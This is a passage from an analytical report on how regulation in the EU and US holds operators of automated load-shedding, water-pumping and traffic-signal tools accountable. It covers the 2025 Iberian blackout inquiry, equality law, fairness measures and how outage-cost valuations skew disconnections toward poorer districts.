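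Those national rules should appear in a risk-preparedness plan, which Regulation (EU) 2019/941 requires from every member state. The government must describe when operators will shed load, which categories of customers have special protection, and why. It must also publish the plan, apart from sensitive details. This comes closer than anything in the AI Act to a public statement of who goes without power. But according to El Español's *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación* (2026), Spain missed its deadline of 5 January 2026 and had still not submitted a plan on 1 October, seventeen months after a blackout across the whole of mainland Spain. The EU had by then opened proceedings against it.

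Article 31 of the Electricity Directive, (EU) 2019/944, may be the most useful provision for a resident who wants to object. It forbids a distribution company to discriminate between network users or classes of users. It is aimed mainly at companies that favor their own affiliates, but the wording is broader. Residents could argue that the company treats customers on feeder A, as a class, worse than the rest. The company would answer that a lower outage cost is an objective reason, and it is hard to predict which argument a regulator would accept.

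The directive's complaint procedure, at least, is better for the resident than the AI Act's. Under Article 60 of the directive, anyone can complain about a distribution company's obligations to the national energy regulator, which normally has two months to decide. The AI Act also allows complaints but gives the complainant no right to a decision.

### Whom European operators must tell

Most notices go to authorities. After a manual disconnection, the transmission operator must report its reasons and the effects to the energy regulator within 30 days. That report would cover the decision to cut 30 MW, but the distribution company chose the feeder, and the code does not require a similar report from it.

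The Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity add shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the first, a critical entity has 24 hours to notify its authority of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service. Under NIS2, a company must send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Where appropriate, it must also tell affected customers. A separate EU network code covers the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows.

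These rules would apply if a hacker changed the values of lost load in the tool. But they would not reveal the pattern of ten disconnections, because each lasts an hour, follows the plan and affects only one district.

### Federal and state rules in the US

Section 205 of the Federal Power Act bars utilities from giving undue preference to any person. It also bars unreasonable differences in service "as between localities", which is almost exactly what feeder A's residents complain about. But the section covers interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates. States regulate local distribution, so section 205 does not apply to the feeders.

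Some state laws fill the gap. Section 453 of California's Public Utilities Code uses nearly the same words as the federal act and applies to the local service of investor-owned utilities. Disputes under such clauses are mostly about prices, but the wording does not exclude outages. A city-owned utility usually answers to its city council instead of the state commission.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards under FERC's supervision, and fines for violations can exceed a million dollars a day. The standard on emergency operations, EOP-011, requires transmission operators to plan for manual load shedding. They must try to keep the circuits for manual shedding separate from those that automatic devices would cut and from those that serve critical loads.

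In this standard, "critical" means essential to the grid. NERC strengthened these provisions after the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when the grid operator ordered up to 20,000 MW of load shedding. Federal investigators found that utilities had worsened the shortage by cutting power to some of the natural gas facilities that supplied fuel to power plants. The standard now gives grounds for protecting a gas compressor, because power plants depend on it, but not a dialysis clinic, which the grid can run without.

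State commissions deal with customers like the clinic. Texas lets a household register as a critical care customer if a physician confirms that someone there depends on electric medical equipment. Registration gives utilities a reason to warn the household, but the state says it does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply. A ventilator in the home will still lose power if the whole feeder goes off.

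California offers a better model for the ten shortages. Its large utilities divide their customers into blocks, exempt circuits with essential services such as hospitals, and disconnect the remaining blocks in rotation. Customers can find their block on their electricity bill. The rotation spreads the outages, and residents know the rule in advance.

Utilities must notify the Department of Energy within an hour when they shed 100 MW or more in an emergency, and NERC's reporting standard uses the same threshold. In the example, each disconnection of feeder A sheds only 30 MW. If the shortages are local, all ten disconnections could happen without a federal report.

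NERC's CIP cybersecurity standards have a similar limit. They govern who may access a control system and how operators document changes to its software. Such documentation would be a useful safeguard for an objective function. Automatic load-shedding systems enter the standards' medium-impact class at 300 MW, and the three feeders together carry only 90 MW.

### AI in the control room

The binding reliability standards have no separate chapter on AI. They assign responsibility to organizations and to system operators, the control-room staff who must hold a NERC certificate. A tool may recommend a disconnection, but a certified person remains answerable for the operator's instructions. Responsibility is clear when a program selects a feeder and waits for approval, but less clear when the program opens the switches itself. Grids have, however, long used simple automatic relays that act without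 human approval.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats these tools as support for the system operator. It raises concerns about poor data, outputs that staff cannot explain, cybersecurity and excessive trust in the software. The paper is advisory, so a utility that ignores it does not breach any standard.

These concerns are all about reliability, not about which districts lose power.

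### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years. The investigation is a recent example of how accountability under sector rules works in practice, though investigators did not find that AI caused the blackout.

**Who investigated the blackout.** EU rules classify grid incidents by severity and require an expert panel to investigate a blackout, which is rated scale 3. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, records on its page *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) that the panel began work on 12 May and met sixteen times. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel because the incident had not affected their companies. The other members came from grid operators, regional coordination centers, national regulators and ACER, the EU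 agency for energy regulators. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had one expert on the panel and the Spanish regulator had three.

Other inquiries ran alongside it. Aagesen Muñoz (2025), the Spanish minister responsible for energy, sent ENTSO-E a government committee's report, which Spain had published on 17 June. Red Eléctrica (2025) submitted its own analysis the same month, with fifteen recommendations. The regional coordination centers, which help neighboring grid operators plan together, also set up an investigation, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

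**Access to data.** The panel had a legal mandate but depended on others for evidence. It received data from the affected grid operators. In May, ENTSO-E (2025) told the Spanish ministry that it had written to Red Eléctrica for the rest, mainly data from distribution companies and power plants. Some of these companies had not consented to Red Eléctrica passing on their data, the panel's co-leader Klaus Kaschnitz said, according to the Greek news outlet Parapolitika. In August, ENTSO-E attributed a delay to "significant difficulties" with several distributors and generators (*28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). Some information was still missing when the panel presented its factual report in October, ECO News reports in *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe*.

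Rinaldi (2025), in *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds*, reports that the industry group Eurelectric accused Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E of not sharing data and objected that distributors' associations had no place on the panel. Their absence matters for load shedding because distributors know which customers are on which feeder.

The panel found that the blackout began with excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. When voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. If they were absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

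ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the sequence of disconnections. Generators producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW in Badajoz nineteen seconds later and 928 MW in several provinces one second after that. Spain had lost about 2,000 MW of generation in twenty seconds. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

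Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It addresses a shortage of generation, but the initial problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. The constraints of the load-shedding tool in the example cover only megawatts, so it too cannot solve a voltage problem, however good its forecast.

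The panel found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Conventional plants were supposed to follow a reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but the rule did not specify how quickly they had to react. Some plants missed the target, and doing so had no financial consequence. Many generators also had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

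In Spain, staff connected shunt reactors by hand to absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the rest could not help because manual switching took too long. Faster automatic control might have helped. This complicates the usual case for human control, since a rule that a person must approve each action would have been no use here.

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout concluded that regulatory frameworks need to adapt to a changing power system. Spain's National Commission on Markets and Competition, CNMC (2026), recommended changes in March, including regular inspection of protection systems, but added that the system had the necessary legal tools and mechanisms at the time of the blackout. Red Eléctrica stressed that its daily calculations assumed power plants would meet their obligations, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and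 oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that the company denied any wrongdoing after the final report. The panel's findings partly support each position, since some rules were weak and some companies had not followed existing ones.

The panel left the question of liability to national authorities. On 17 April 2026, almost a year after the blackout, the CNMC announced its first sanction proceedings. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports one against Red Eléctrica and nineteen against power plants. The number later reached 56, according to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*. Three concern alleged very serious infringements by Red Eléctrica and the operators of nuclear plants.

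The regulator explained in CNMC (2026) that opening a case does not attribute the blackout to the company, and that some of these cases concern conduct on other days. Each case may take nine to eighteen months. The nuclear industry's association says that the proceedings against its members have nothing to do with the blackout.

By 3 December 2026, the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that these are for minor infringements and are capped at 600,000 euros. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) adds that the regulator could reduce some charges from serious to minor. Larger fines are still possible, because Spanish law allows up to 60 million euros for very serious infringements. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports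 that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last.

The CNMC also examined how power was restored, in a report of 30 September 2026 that covered nine hydroelectric plants and one distribution company, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). The regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand. Some plants in the contingency plans were unavailable when operators needed them.

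The panel carried out an impressive technical inquiry, reconstructing events second by second across two countries and publishing what it found. But holding anyone responsible has been slow, and nineteen months later the first fines were still only proposals. An AI authority would have some advantages in a similar case involving a high-risk tool, because it could demand documentation and logs directly from the provider. However, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have run out in October 2025, five months before the panel published its final report.

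The procedure would also not help customers on feeder A. EU rules require an expert panel only for major incidents, and ten local disconnections of 30 MW are not major. In a total blackout everyone loses power, so the inquiry had to explain why the system collapsed, not how customers were chosen for disconnection. Questions of fairness between districts would arise mainly in the load shedding just before the collapse and in the order of reconnection afterward. ENTSO-E's briefing does not break down either by district.

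### Water supply

Water law protects quality more precisely than continuity of supply. The EU's Drinking Water Directive, (EU) 2020/2184, sets limits for contaminants and requires suppliers to manage risks from the source to the tap. Article 16 requires member states to improve or maintain access to drinking water for everyone, particularly vulnerable and marginalized groups. This gives poor districts a stronger claim than they have under electricity law, but the duty falls on governments, and the article does not specify whose water pressure a company may reduce in a drought.

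National laws sometimes go further. France forbids suppliers to cut off water to a main residence over unpaid bills. This ban governs decisions about individual households' accounts, while a pump scheduler affects people by lowering the pressure or shortening the hours of supply for a whole zone.

A scheduler that minimizes energy can treat districts unfairly because pumping water to higher ground takes more energy. Lifting 100 cubic meters of water by 50 meters takes at least 13.6 kWh, five times as much as lifting it by 10 meters. The scheduler will therefore tend to reduce supply to the highest district, whether its residents are rich or poor. If nothing else limits the plan, that district could have weak pressure every evening while residents in the valley notice no change.

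In the United States, a common engineering rule prevents the worst of this. Many states require at least 20 pounds per square inch throughout the network, mainly because low pressure can let contaminants into the pipes. This constraint protects every district equally, and a scheduler cannot override it to save energy. Service can still be unequal above that level, but the rule guarantees a minimum, which the formula for the three feeders does not.

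The Safe Drinking Water Act requires American water suppliers to warn the public of the most serious threats to water quality within 24 hours. Suppliers that serve more than 3,300 people must also assess their risks and resilience every five years, and the Act expressly includes automated systems in that assessment. A supplier certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has done the assessment but does not submit it. Residents generally cannot read the assessment, and perhaps they should not, for security reasons. A supplier could still publish what its scheduler minimizes and the lowest pressure the scheduler allows in each zone without helping an attacker much.

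California has declared a human right to safe, affordable and accessible water. State agencies must consider this right when they make policies, but it does not give residents a direct way to challenge a pump schedule.

Responsibility for investigating water supply failures is divided among several bodies. Health authorities look into contamination, economic regulators, where they exist, look into poor service, and EU suppliers that are critical entities report major disruptions, as power companies do. These bodies may all consider repeated low pressure in a district outside their remit if the pressure stays within legal limits.

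### Road traffic

A traffic signal controller delays people by seconds or minutes, so each delay matters less than a power cut. But these delays are far more common, and pedestrians who wait too long may cross on red.

Signal-timing rules are mainly meant to prevent collisions. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (11th edition, December 2023) recommends a yellow light of three to six seconds and bases pedestrian crossing times on a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second. At that speed, a pedestrian needs 20 seconds to cross a 70-foot road. In Europe, national guidelines set most timings, while the European standard EN 12675 covers the functional safety of signal controllers, including protection against conflicting green signals.

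These rules work well as constraints on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It can learn any signal pattern that keeps yellow lights and crossing times within the limits. But the manual does not limit how much longer people in one neighborhood may wait than people in another.

Suppose a main road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and a side street 50. Making every vehicle on the main road wait 10 seconds adds 10,000 vehicle-seconds of delay. Making every vehicle from the side street wait a minute adds only 3,000. A controller that minimizes total delay will keep the side street waiting. It may also ignore pedestrians and bus passengers unless someone gives their delay a weight in the reward function.

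Under the EU's directive on intelligent transport systems (2010/40/EU), these systems should not discriminate against vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, in their access to transport applications and services. This principle of equal access could support an objection to a traffic signal controller that never detects pedestrians, but it does not address differences between districts.

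Operators rarely have to explain signal timing. A city may announce a new control system or put it through a procurement vote, but neither the American manual nor EU traffic law requires the city to publish the reward its controller maximizes. A driver who calls to complain about a junction will probably reach someone who can look up its timing plan, but a junction run by a learned controller may have no fixed plan.

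After a collision, the police and the courts usually establish what happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates only the highway crashes it selects. EU law requires independent investigations of serious aviation and rail accidents, but not road accidents. A controller that delayed an ambulance might therefore get less scrutiny than a signal fault on a railway. No one investigates ordinary waiting, so a city that wants to know which neighborhoods have the longest waits has to measure them itself.

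### Gaps that remain

The table covers tools that are not high-risk under the AI Act, which is the usual case. It leaves out equality law, which applies in all three sectors.

| Sector | Fairness between districts | Explanation of the tool's goal to the public | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, EU | A general ban on discrimination between users, but no limit on repeated disconnections | National plans name protected customers; distributors need not publish an objective function | Expert panels for major incidents; regulators decide individual complaints |
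| Electricity, US | The federal ban on unreasonable differences between localities does not reach feeders; state rules vary | Rotation is public in parts of California; no general duty to explain a formula | Federal reports on emergency load shedding start at 100 MW, so small repeated outages can go unnoticed |
| Water, EU | Governments must protect access for vulnerable groups; no common rule for sharing low pressure | Information focuses on water quality | Depends on the country and on whether the problem concerns health or service |
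| Water, US | Minimum pressure in many states, but no rule on differences above it | Risk assessments stay with the supplier | State and federal agencies concentrate on quality |
| Road traffic, EU | A principle of equal access for vulnerable road users, but no comparison of districts | No duty to publish what a signal controller minimizes | No required independent body for road accidents |
| Road traffic, US | Safety minimums for each junction, but no limit on unequal waiting | No duty to publish what a signal controller minimizes | Selected crashes only, and no review of ordinary delays |

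## Testing whether an allocation is fair

Equality law applies to a network company whether or not its software is AI. A company can break it by using a spreadsheet that assigns every outage to one district. But the law protects only certain characteristics, and poverty is rarely one of them. The residents on feeder A would have to show, for example, that the outages fall mainly on people of a particular ethnic origin. Suppose each feeder serves 20,000 households, and an ethnic minority makes up 60% of the households on feeder A, 20% on B and 10% on C.

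### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) covers the supply of goods and services to the public, including electricity. It prohibits direct discrimination, or treating someone worse because of racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend such a rule only by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

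The leading case on electricity is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015). In 1999 and 2000, a Bulgarian distribution company put all the electricity meters in one mainly Roma district on pylons, six to seven meters above the ground, compared with 1.7 meters in other districts. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she could not check her meter and believed the company was overcharging her.

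According to the blog EU Law Analysis (2015), the company's lawyer told the hearing that the placement of meters was a technical decision by engineers, who looked at the situation of the district and not at individual payment records. Anyone who runs a load-shedding tool would recognize this defense. Customers could not appeal the placement of their meters.

The Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnic origin had determined it. If not, it was still likely to be indirect discrimination, which requires neither a discriminatory motive nor an especially serious disadvantage. The practice need only affect a considerably higher proportion of people of one ethnic origin. Residents who were not Roma could also rely on the directive, because they suffered the same treatment.

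The Court also held that all customers of one distributor in an urban area are in a comparable situation for access to a meter, whichever district they live in. A judge could extend this reasoning to outages, but the company could reply that feeders differ in ways that meters do not, since one may supply a hospital, for instance.

Once residents establish facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove there was none. The Bulgarian company argued that tampering in the district was "common knowledge", but the Court did not accept this as proof. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but it told the Bulgarian court to examine whether less restrictive measures would work. Other distributors had reportedly returned their meters to a normal height. Even if no less restrictive measure would work, the harm to residents had to be proportionate,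 and the Court indicated that the harm was probably disproportionate. According to the Open Society Foundations, the Bulgarian court never had to decide because the company agreed to lower the meters first.

The load-shedding company would have difficulty passing the same test. Preventing a blackout is a legitimate aim, and disconnecting feeder A helps to achieve it. But disconnecting B or C gives the network the same 30 MW of relief, so the company does not need to choose A every time. To justify doing so, it would have to rely on a second aim, keeping the total cost of outages low.

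Cost is a weak justification in EU equality law. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about job-sharing, the Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely on the ground that avoiding it would cost more. The load-shedding company could answer that it is not protecting its own profits, because its customers bear the outage costs. That argument is better, but the company would then have to defend the values of lost load in court.

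### Disparate impact in the United States

American law uses the term "disparate impact" for much the same idea. Its main source for public services is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. A utility that uses a federal grant to help run its network must comply.

Courts once looked closely at how cities distributed services. In *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw* (1971), a federal appeals court did not require direct proof of intent to discriminate when it ruled against a Mississippi town where 97% of the homes without sanitary sewers were in Black neighborhoods. Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Court reads Title VI the same way.

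Agency regulations filled the gap. The Justice Department's 1966 version prohibited recipients of its funds from using criteria that had the *effect* of discriminating. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce these regulations, so residents had to persuade an agency to do so.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its effects test on 10 December 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it took no public comments, relying on an exception for rules about grants and similar matters. On 11 June 2026, the Department of Transportation (2026) removed the test for traffic projects that it funds. For water, *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the Environmental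 Protection Agency sent a similar rule for White House review in August.

The test for energy funding has lasted longer. In *Rescinding Regulations Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs or Activities* (2025), the Department of Energy announced a repeal that would take effect unless the department received significant objections. The repeal would end the department's long-standing ban on discriminatory effects, according to the Harvard program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia objected in a letter published by the Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025). The department has not withdrawn the repeal but has postponed it five times, and its 2026 notice under the same title moves the date to 28 December 2026.

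The Department of Justice argues that agencies cannot prohibit what Title VI permits. This argument has some support in *Sandoval*, where the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid but saw "considerable tension" between them and its own decisions. The Department also argues that the effects test pushes organizations to consider race to avoid liability. This argument is less persuasive for load shedding, because a company can limit repeated outages on every feeder without considering anyone's race.

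Residents would find it very hard to prove discriminatory intent when a formula decides the allocation. The load-shedding tool has no racial input, and a company that knows about the pattern does not necessarily intend it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that a decision-maker chose a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Fewer federal lawyers are now available to look for such proof. The Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026) found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys by the spring of 2026.

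Some states still prohibit discriminatory effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, applies to state and local government and lets people sue, so it could cover a city-owned utility.

### Measures of an unequal burden

A company needs numbers to know whether it has a problem. Let *n*(*f*) be the number of outages on feeder *f* in a winter, *k* the number of feeders and *N* the total number of outages. Here *k* is 3 and *N* is 10. Four measures are common:

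- **Equal shares:** each feeder takes *N*/*k* outages. Ten does not divide evenly by three, so the nearest plan is four, three and three.
- **Largest burden:** the highest value of *n*(*f*).
- **Gini coefficient:** the sum of |*n*(*f*) − *n*(*g*)| over all ordered pairs of feeders, divided by 2 × *k* × *N*. It is 0 when all feeders have the same number of outages. With three feeders, its maximum is 0.67.
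- **Price of fairness:** (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost.

The table applies them to four plans. It also compares the average hours without power for minority households with the average for everyone else.

| Outages on A, B, C | Total cost | Price of fairness | Largest burden | Gini | Average hours, minority and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1.2 million euros | 0% | 10 | 0.67 | 6.7 and 1.9 |
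| 5, 5, 0 | 1.5 million euros | 25% | 5 | 0.33 | 4.4 and 2.9 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 1.56 million euros | 30% | 6 | 0.27 | 4.7 and 2.8 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.74 million euros | 45% | 4 | 0.07 | 3.7 and 3.2 |

The second and third plans rank differently under the two measures. The largest burden is lower when A and B take five outages each, but the Gini coefficient is lower when A takes six and the others take two. A company that worries about repeated harm to one district should prefer the plan with the smaller largest burden, while one that wants every district to contribute should prefer the plan with the lower Gini coefficient. This is a value judgment that can't be calculated, so the company should select its measure before it sees the results.

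The Gini coefficient also does not depend on who lives where, so it would still be 0.67 if the tool disconnected feeder C ten times instead of A. The last column is closer to what a court would want to see. Under the lowest-cost plan, the average minority household is without power 3.5 times as long as other households. Rotation reduces that ratio to about 1.15, and some disparity remains because feeder A takes the extra outage. The company could give that outage to C for an additional 120,000 euros.

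Chance is an unlikely explanation for one feeder losing power in all ten shortages. If the company drew the feeder by lot each time, the same feeder would come up every time in only 3 of the 59,049 possible plans. On a real network with several hundred feeders, an analyst can randomly reassign the outages among eligible feeders thousands of times and count how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the real one. Even when this test rules out luck, it cannot show whether the cause is a legitimate technical need.

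### Adding a limit to the load-shedding tool

An hour without power costs least on feeder A, at 120,000 euros against 180,000 on B and 240,000 on C, so the solver selects A every time. To limit each feeder to five outages, the company adds one constraint for each feeder:

sum of *x*(*f*, *t*) over all ten shortages ≤ 5

The solver assigns outages to the cheapest feeder until it reaches the limit, then to the next cheapest. Feeders A and B take five outages each, for 600,000 + 900,000 = 1.5 million euros. For near-equal rotation, the company requires that no two feeders differ by more than one outage. The solver then assigns four outages to A and three to each of the other two feeders, for 480,000 + 540,000 + 720,000 = 1.74 million euros.

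The limit has a practical weakness, because nobody knows at the start of winter how many shortages there will be. A tool that selects the cheapest feeder still under its limit will disconnect A in the first five shortages. If a mild winter has only five, A is disconnected every time, just as it would be without the limit. Rotation handles this uncertainty better. The tool counts each feeder's outages and chooses among those with the fewest so far, so no feeder is ever more than one outage ahead of another.

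Another approach is to put fairness into the objective function as a penalty. The tool minimizes the total cost plus a fixed amount for each outage on the feeder that has the most. The plan can change abruptly with the size of the penalty, even though this approach looks more flexible than a strict limit. Moving one outage from A to B adds 60,000 euros to the total cost. If the penalty is 59,000 euros, the tool leaves all ten outages on A, but at 61,000 it moves five of them to B. There is no penalty size at which eight outages on A and two on B is the single best plan. A strict limit is also easier to explain to residents and to audit.

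### How willingness to pay steers outages toward poor districts

The load-shedding tool has no data on income, but its values of lost load can still reflect income. Suppose an hour without power harms every household equally, and a survey measures that harm by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. People with less money will give lower amounts because each euro matters more to them.

Economists often represent this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If *y* is a household's monthly income and *h* is the loss of well-being from one outage, the most it would pay to avoid the outage is

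*w* = *y* × (1 − e^(−*h*))

The household's offer is therefore a fixed percentage of its income. If that percentage is 0.3% and monthly incomes are 2,000 euros on feeder A, 3,000 on B and 4,000 on C, the households offer 6, 9 and 12 euros. With 20,000 households on each 30 MW feeder, the average household uses 1.5 kWh in an hour. Dividing the offers by that amount gives 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 euros per megawatt-hour, the same values as in the load-shedding tool.

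The households suffered the same harm, yet the tool disconnects the poorest ten times. The difference in outage costs that seems to justify the plan here comes entirely from differences in income. Real surveys also reflect differences in need, such as electric heating or medical equipment, and a company should try to separate the effects of income and need.

One correction is to weight each euro by the income of the person who would pay it. The Green Book, the British government's guidance on appraisal, suggests weights inversely proportional to income raised to the power of 1.3. With feeder B as the reference, the weighted values are about 6,800 for A, 6,000 for B and 5,500 for C. The tool then disconnects feeder C in all ten shortages, so weighting alone does not spread the outages.

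A simpler correction is to use one value of lost load for everyone. EU electricity law already requires a single published estimate for a country, or for each price zone, when governments set a reliability standard. If the company used one value for all three feeders, rotation would have the same estimated cost as every other plan. The 45% price of fairness therefore depends as much on the survey as on the network.

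### Who lost power in Texas and elsewhere

The Texas winter storm of February 2021 is the best-studied recent case of large-scale load shedding. In a survey by the University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs, 69% of respondents lost power at some point during the week of the storm, for an average of 42 hours.

*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compared satellite images of nighttime lights before and during the blackouts. It matched the images with census data and found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas. The method covers the whole state without data from utilities. However, a satellite records each place only briefly at night, clouds and snow distort the readings, and a dark area may have lost power because of a broken line rather than an operator's decision.

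*Community-Scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm of 2021 and Its Managed Power Outage* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used phone location data to infer outages in Harris County, which includes Houston. It found that low-income and minority areas had more extensive and longer outages. This evidence is also indirect, because phone activity can fall when people leave home. But the two studies use different data and point in the same direction, which makes it less likely that measurement error alone explains the findings.

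Neither study shows that anyone chose districts by race, and under the Texas rules a gap could arise without such a choice. Utilities exempted circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites, and held back those reserved for automatic disconnection. They were ordered to shed so much load that many had too few circuits left to rotate the outages. Customers on the remaining circuits went without power for days, while homes that happened to share a circuit with a hospital kept theirs. The utilities' switching records could provide better evidence than satellite images of whether this explains the racial gap.

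Evidence from storms shows a smaller difference. *Socioeconomic Vulnerability and Differential Impact of Severe Weather-Induced Power Outages* (Ganz, Duan and Ji, 2023) examined eight major storms that cut off about 15 million customers in 588 US counties. The study divided the counties into ten equal groups by socioeconomic status. Each step down in status was associated with outages about 6% longer, or roughly 170 minutes. The gap is modest for outages that often lasted days, and remoteness or the extent of damage may account for part of it. Storms also differ from load shedding because the weather determines where the power first fails.

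Poor districts do not always fare worse. In October 2019, California's largest utility shut off lines to prevent wildfires, and nearly all of Marin County, one of the richest in the state, lost power. The utility selected lines by fire risk, and many expensive homes stand on wooded hills. A company therefore has to count its own outages to find out whether they follow the Texas pattern.

### What fairness costs in larger networks

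Fairness looks expensive in this example because the three feeders' values of lost load are so far apart. For feeders of equal size, the long-run price of full rotation is the average value divided by the lowest value, minus one. That is 50% for these feeders. The price over ten shortages is slightly lower, at 45%, because A, the feeder with the lowest value, takes the extra outage. If the values were 5,800, 6,000 and 6,200 euros, the long-run price would be only 3.4%.

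In theory, the price can be very high. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) covers a broad class of problems in which each party could gain the same maximum on its own. It proves that a planner who puts the worst-off party first loses at most 25% of the total benefit with three parties and 67% with ten. These limits apply to shared benefits, not to outage costs. If one district's value of lost load is close to zero, the price of rotation has no upper limit.

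Simulation results are more encouraging. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, tested fairness terms for wildfire shutoffs, in which an operator switches off power lines that might start a fire. They combined a model network in the southwestern United States with California demand data and fire-risk forecasts for the 2021 season. Their program repeatedly planned the next shutoffs as the season progressed, taking account of who had already lost power. It shared outages much more evenly, with limited effect on total load shedding and fire risk.

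They explain that the cost is low because many combinations of lines can be switched off to reduce the fire risk by about the same amount, but they cut off different communities. The operator can then choose among nearly equally good plans. This probably applies to many large networks, though a model cannot show how often a real control room would have such a choice.

Solar power raises the same problem in a milder form. When panels on a local line produce too much, the voltage rises, and the operator may order some owners to reduce their output. The solution that wastes the least power often places most of the reduction on owners at the far end of the line, where the voltage is highest. Adding a fairness term to the objective function spreads the reductions but wastes more solar power. *Improving Fairness in Photovoltaic Curtailments via Daily Topology Reconfiguration for Voltage Control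 in Power Distribution Networks* (Gupta and Molzahn, 2024) avoids most of that loss by changing which switches are open each day, so that different owners are in the unfavorable position. Spreading the reductions over time wasted less power than spreading them within each hour.

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of formula. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky et al., 2024) simulated power shutoffs and burying power lines on a synthetic Texas network, and tested a policy that reserved 40% of the benefits for communities that a federal index classed as disadvantaged. The policy could still fail some communities with a high fire risk, and Indigenous groups did especially badly. The paper attributes this mainly to the index, which merges many kinds of disadvantage and averages them over whole areas. Explicit protections for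 each group worked better. A power company that checks only "disadvantaged districts" as one category could miss the same problem.

### Efficiency with compensation

Some economists would object to rotation altogether. They would argue that if an outage costs less on feeder A, the company should always disconnect A and compensate its residents. Compared with near-equal rotation, feeder A would have six more outages, which would cost its residents 720,000 euros at the company's own values. The other two districts would avoid outage costs of 1.26 million euros, so they could pay A's residents the full 720,000 and still be 540,000 euros better off. Each household on A would receive 36 euros, and each household on B and C would pay 18.

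On this view, rotation wastes money to spread the discomfort equally. The argument is strongest when customers agree in advance. In *Priority Service*, Chao and Wilson (1987) proposed letting customers pay less if they agree to lose power earlier. Many factories already have such contracts. Households on a shared feeder cannot choose separately unless the company can disconnect them individually through smart meters.

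The first difficulty is that the losers must actually be compensated. A plan can look efficient because the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. The load-shedding tool minimizes costs in this way, and its formula includes no compensation. Actual compensation schemes often leave out short outages. Britain's standards, for example, provide payments to customers who have at least four interruptions of three hours or more in a year, so the residents of feeder A would receive nothing for ten one-hour outages.

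The amount is also open to dispute. The 36 euros come from what poor households said they would pay to avoid six outages, but people usually demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. If the harm is equal on both feeders, 36 euros also looks too low because the same six hours would be valued at 72 euros on feeder C. A payment based on the lower figure repeats the bias that sent the outages to feeder A.

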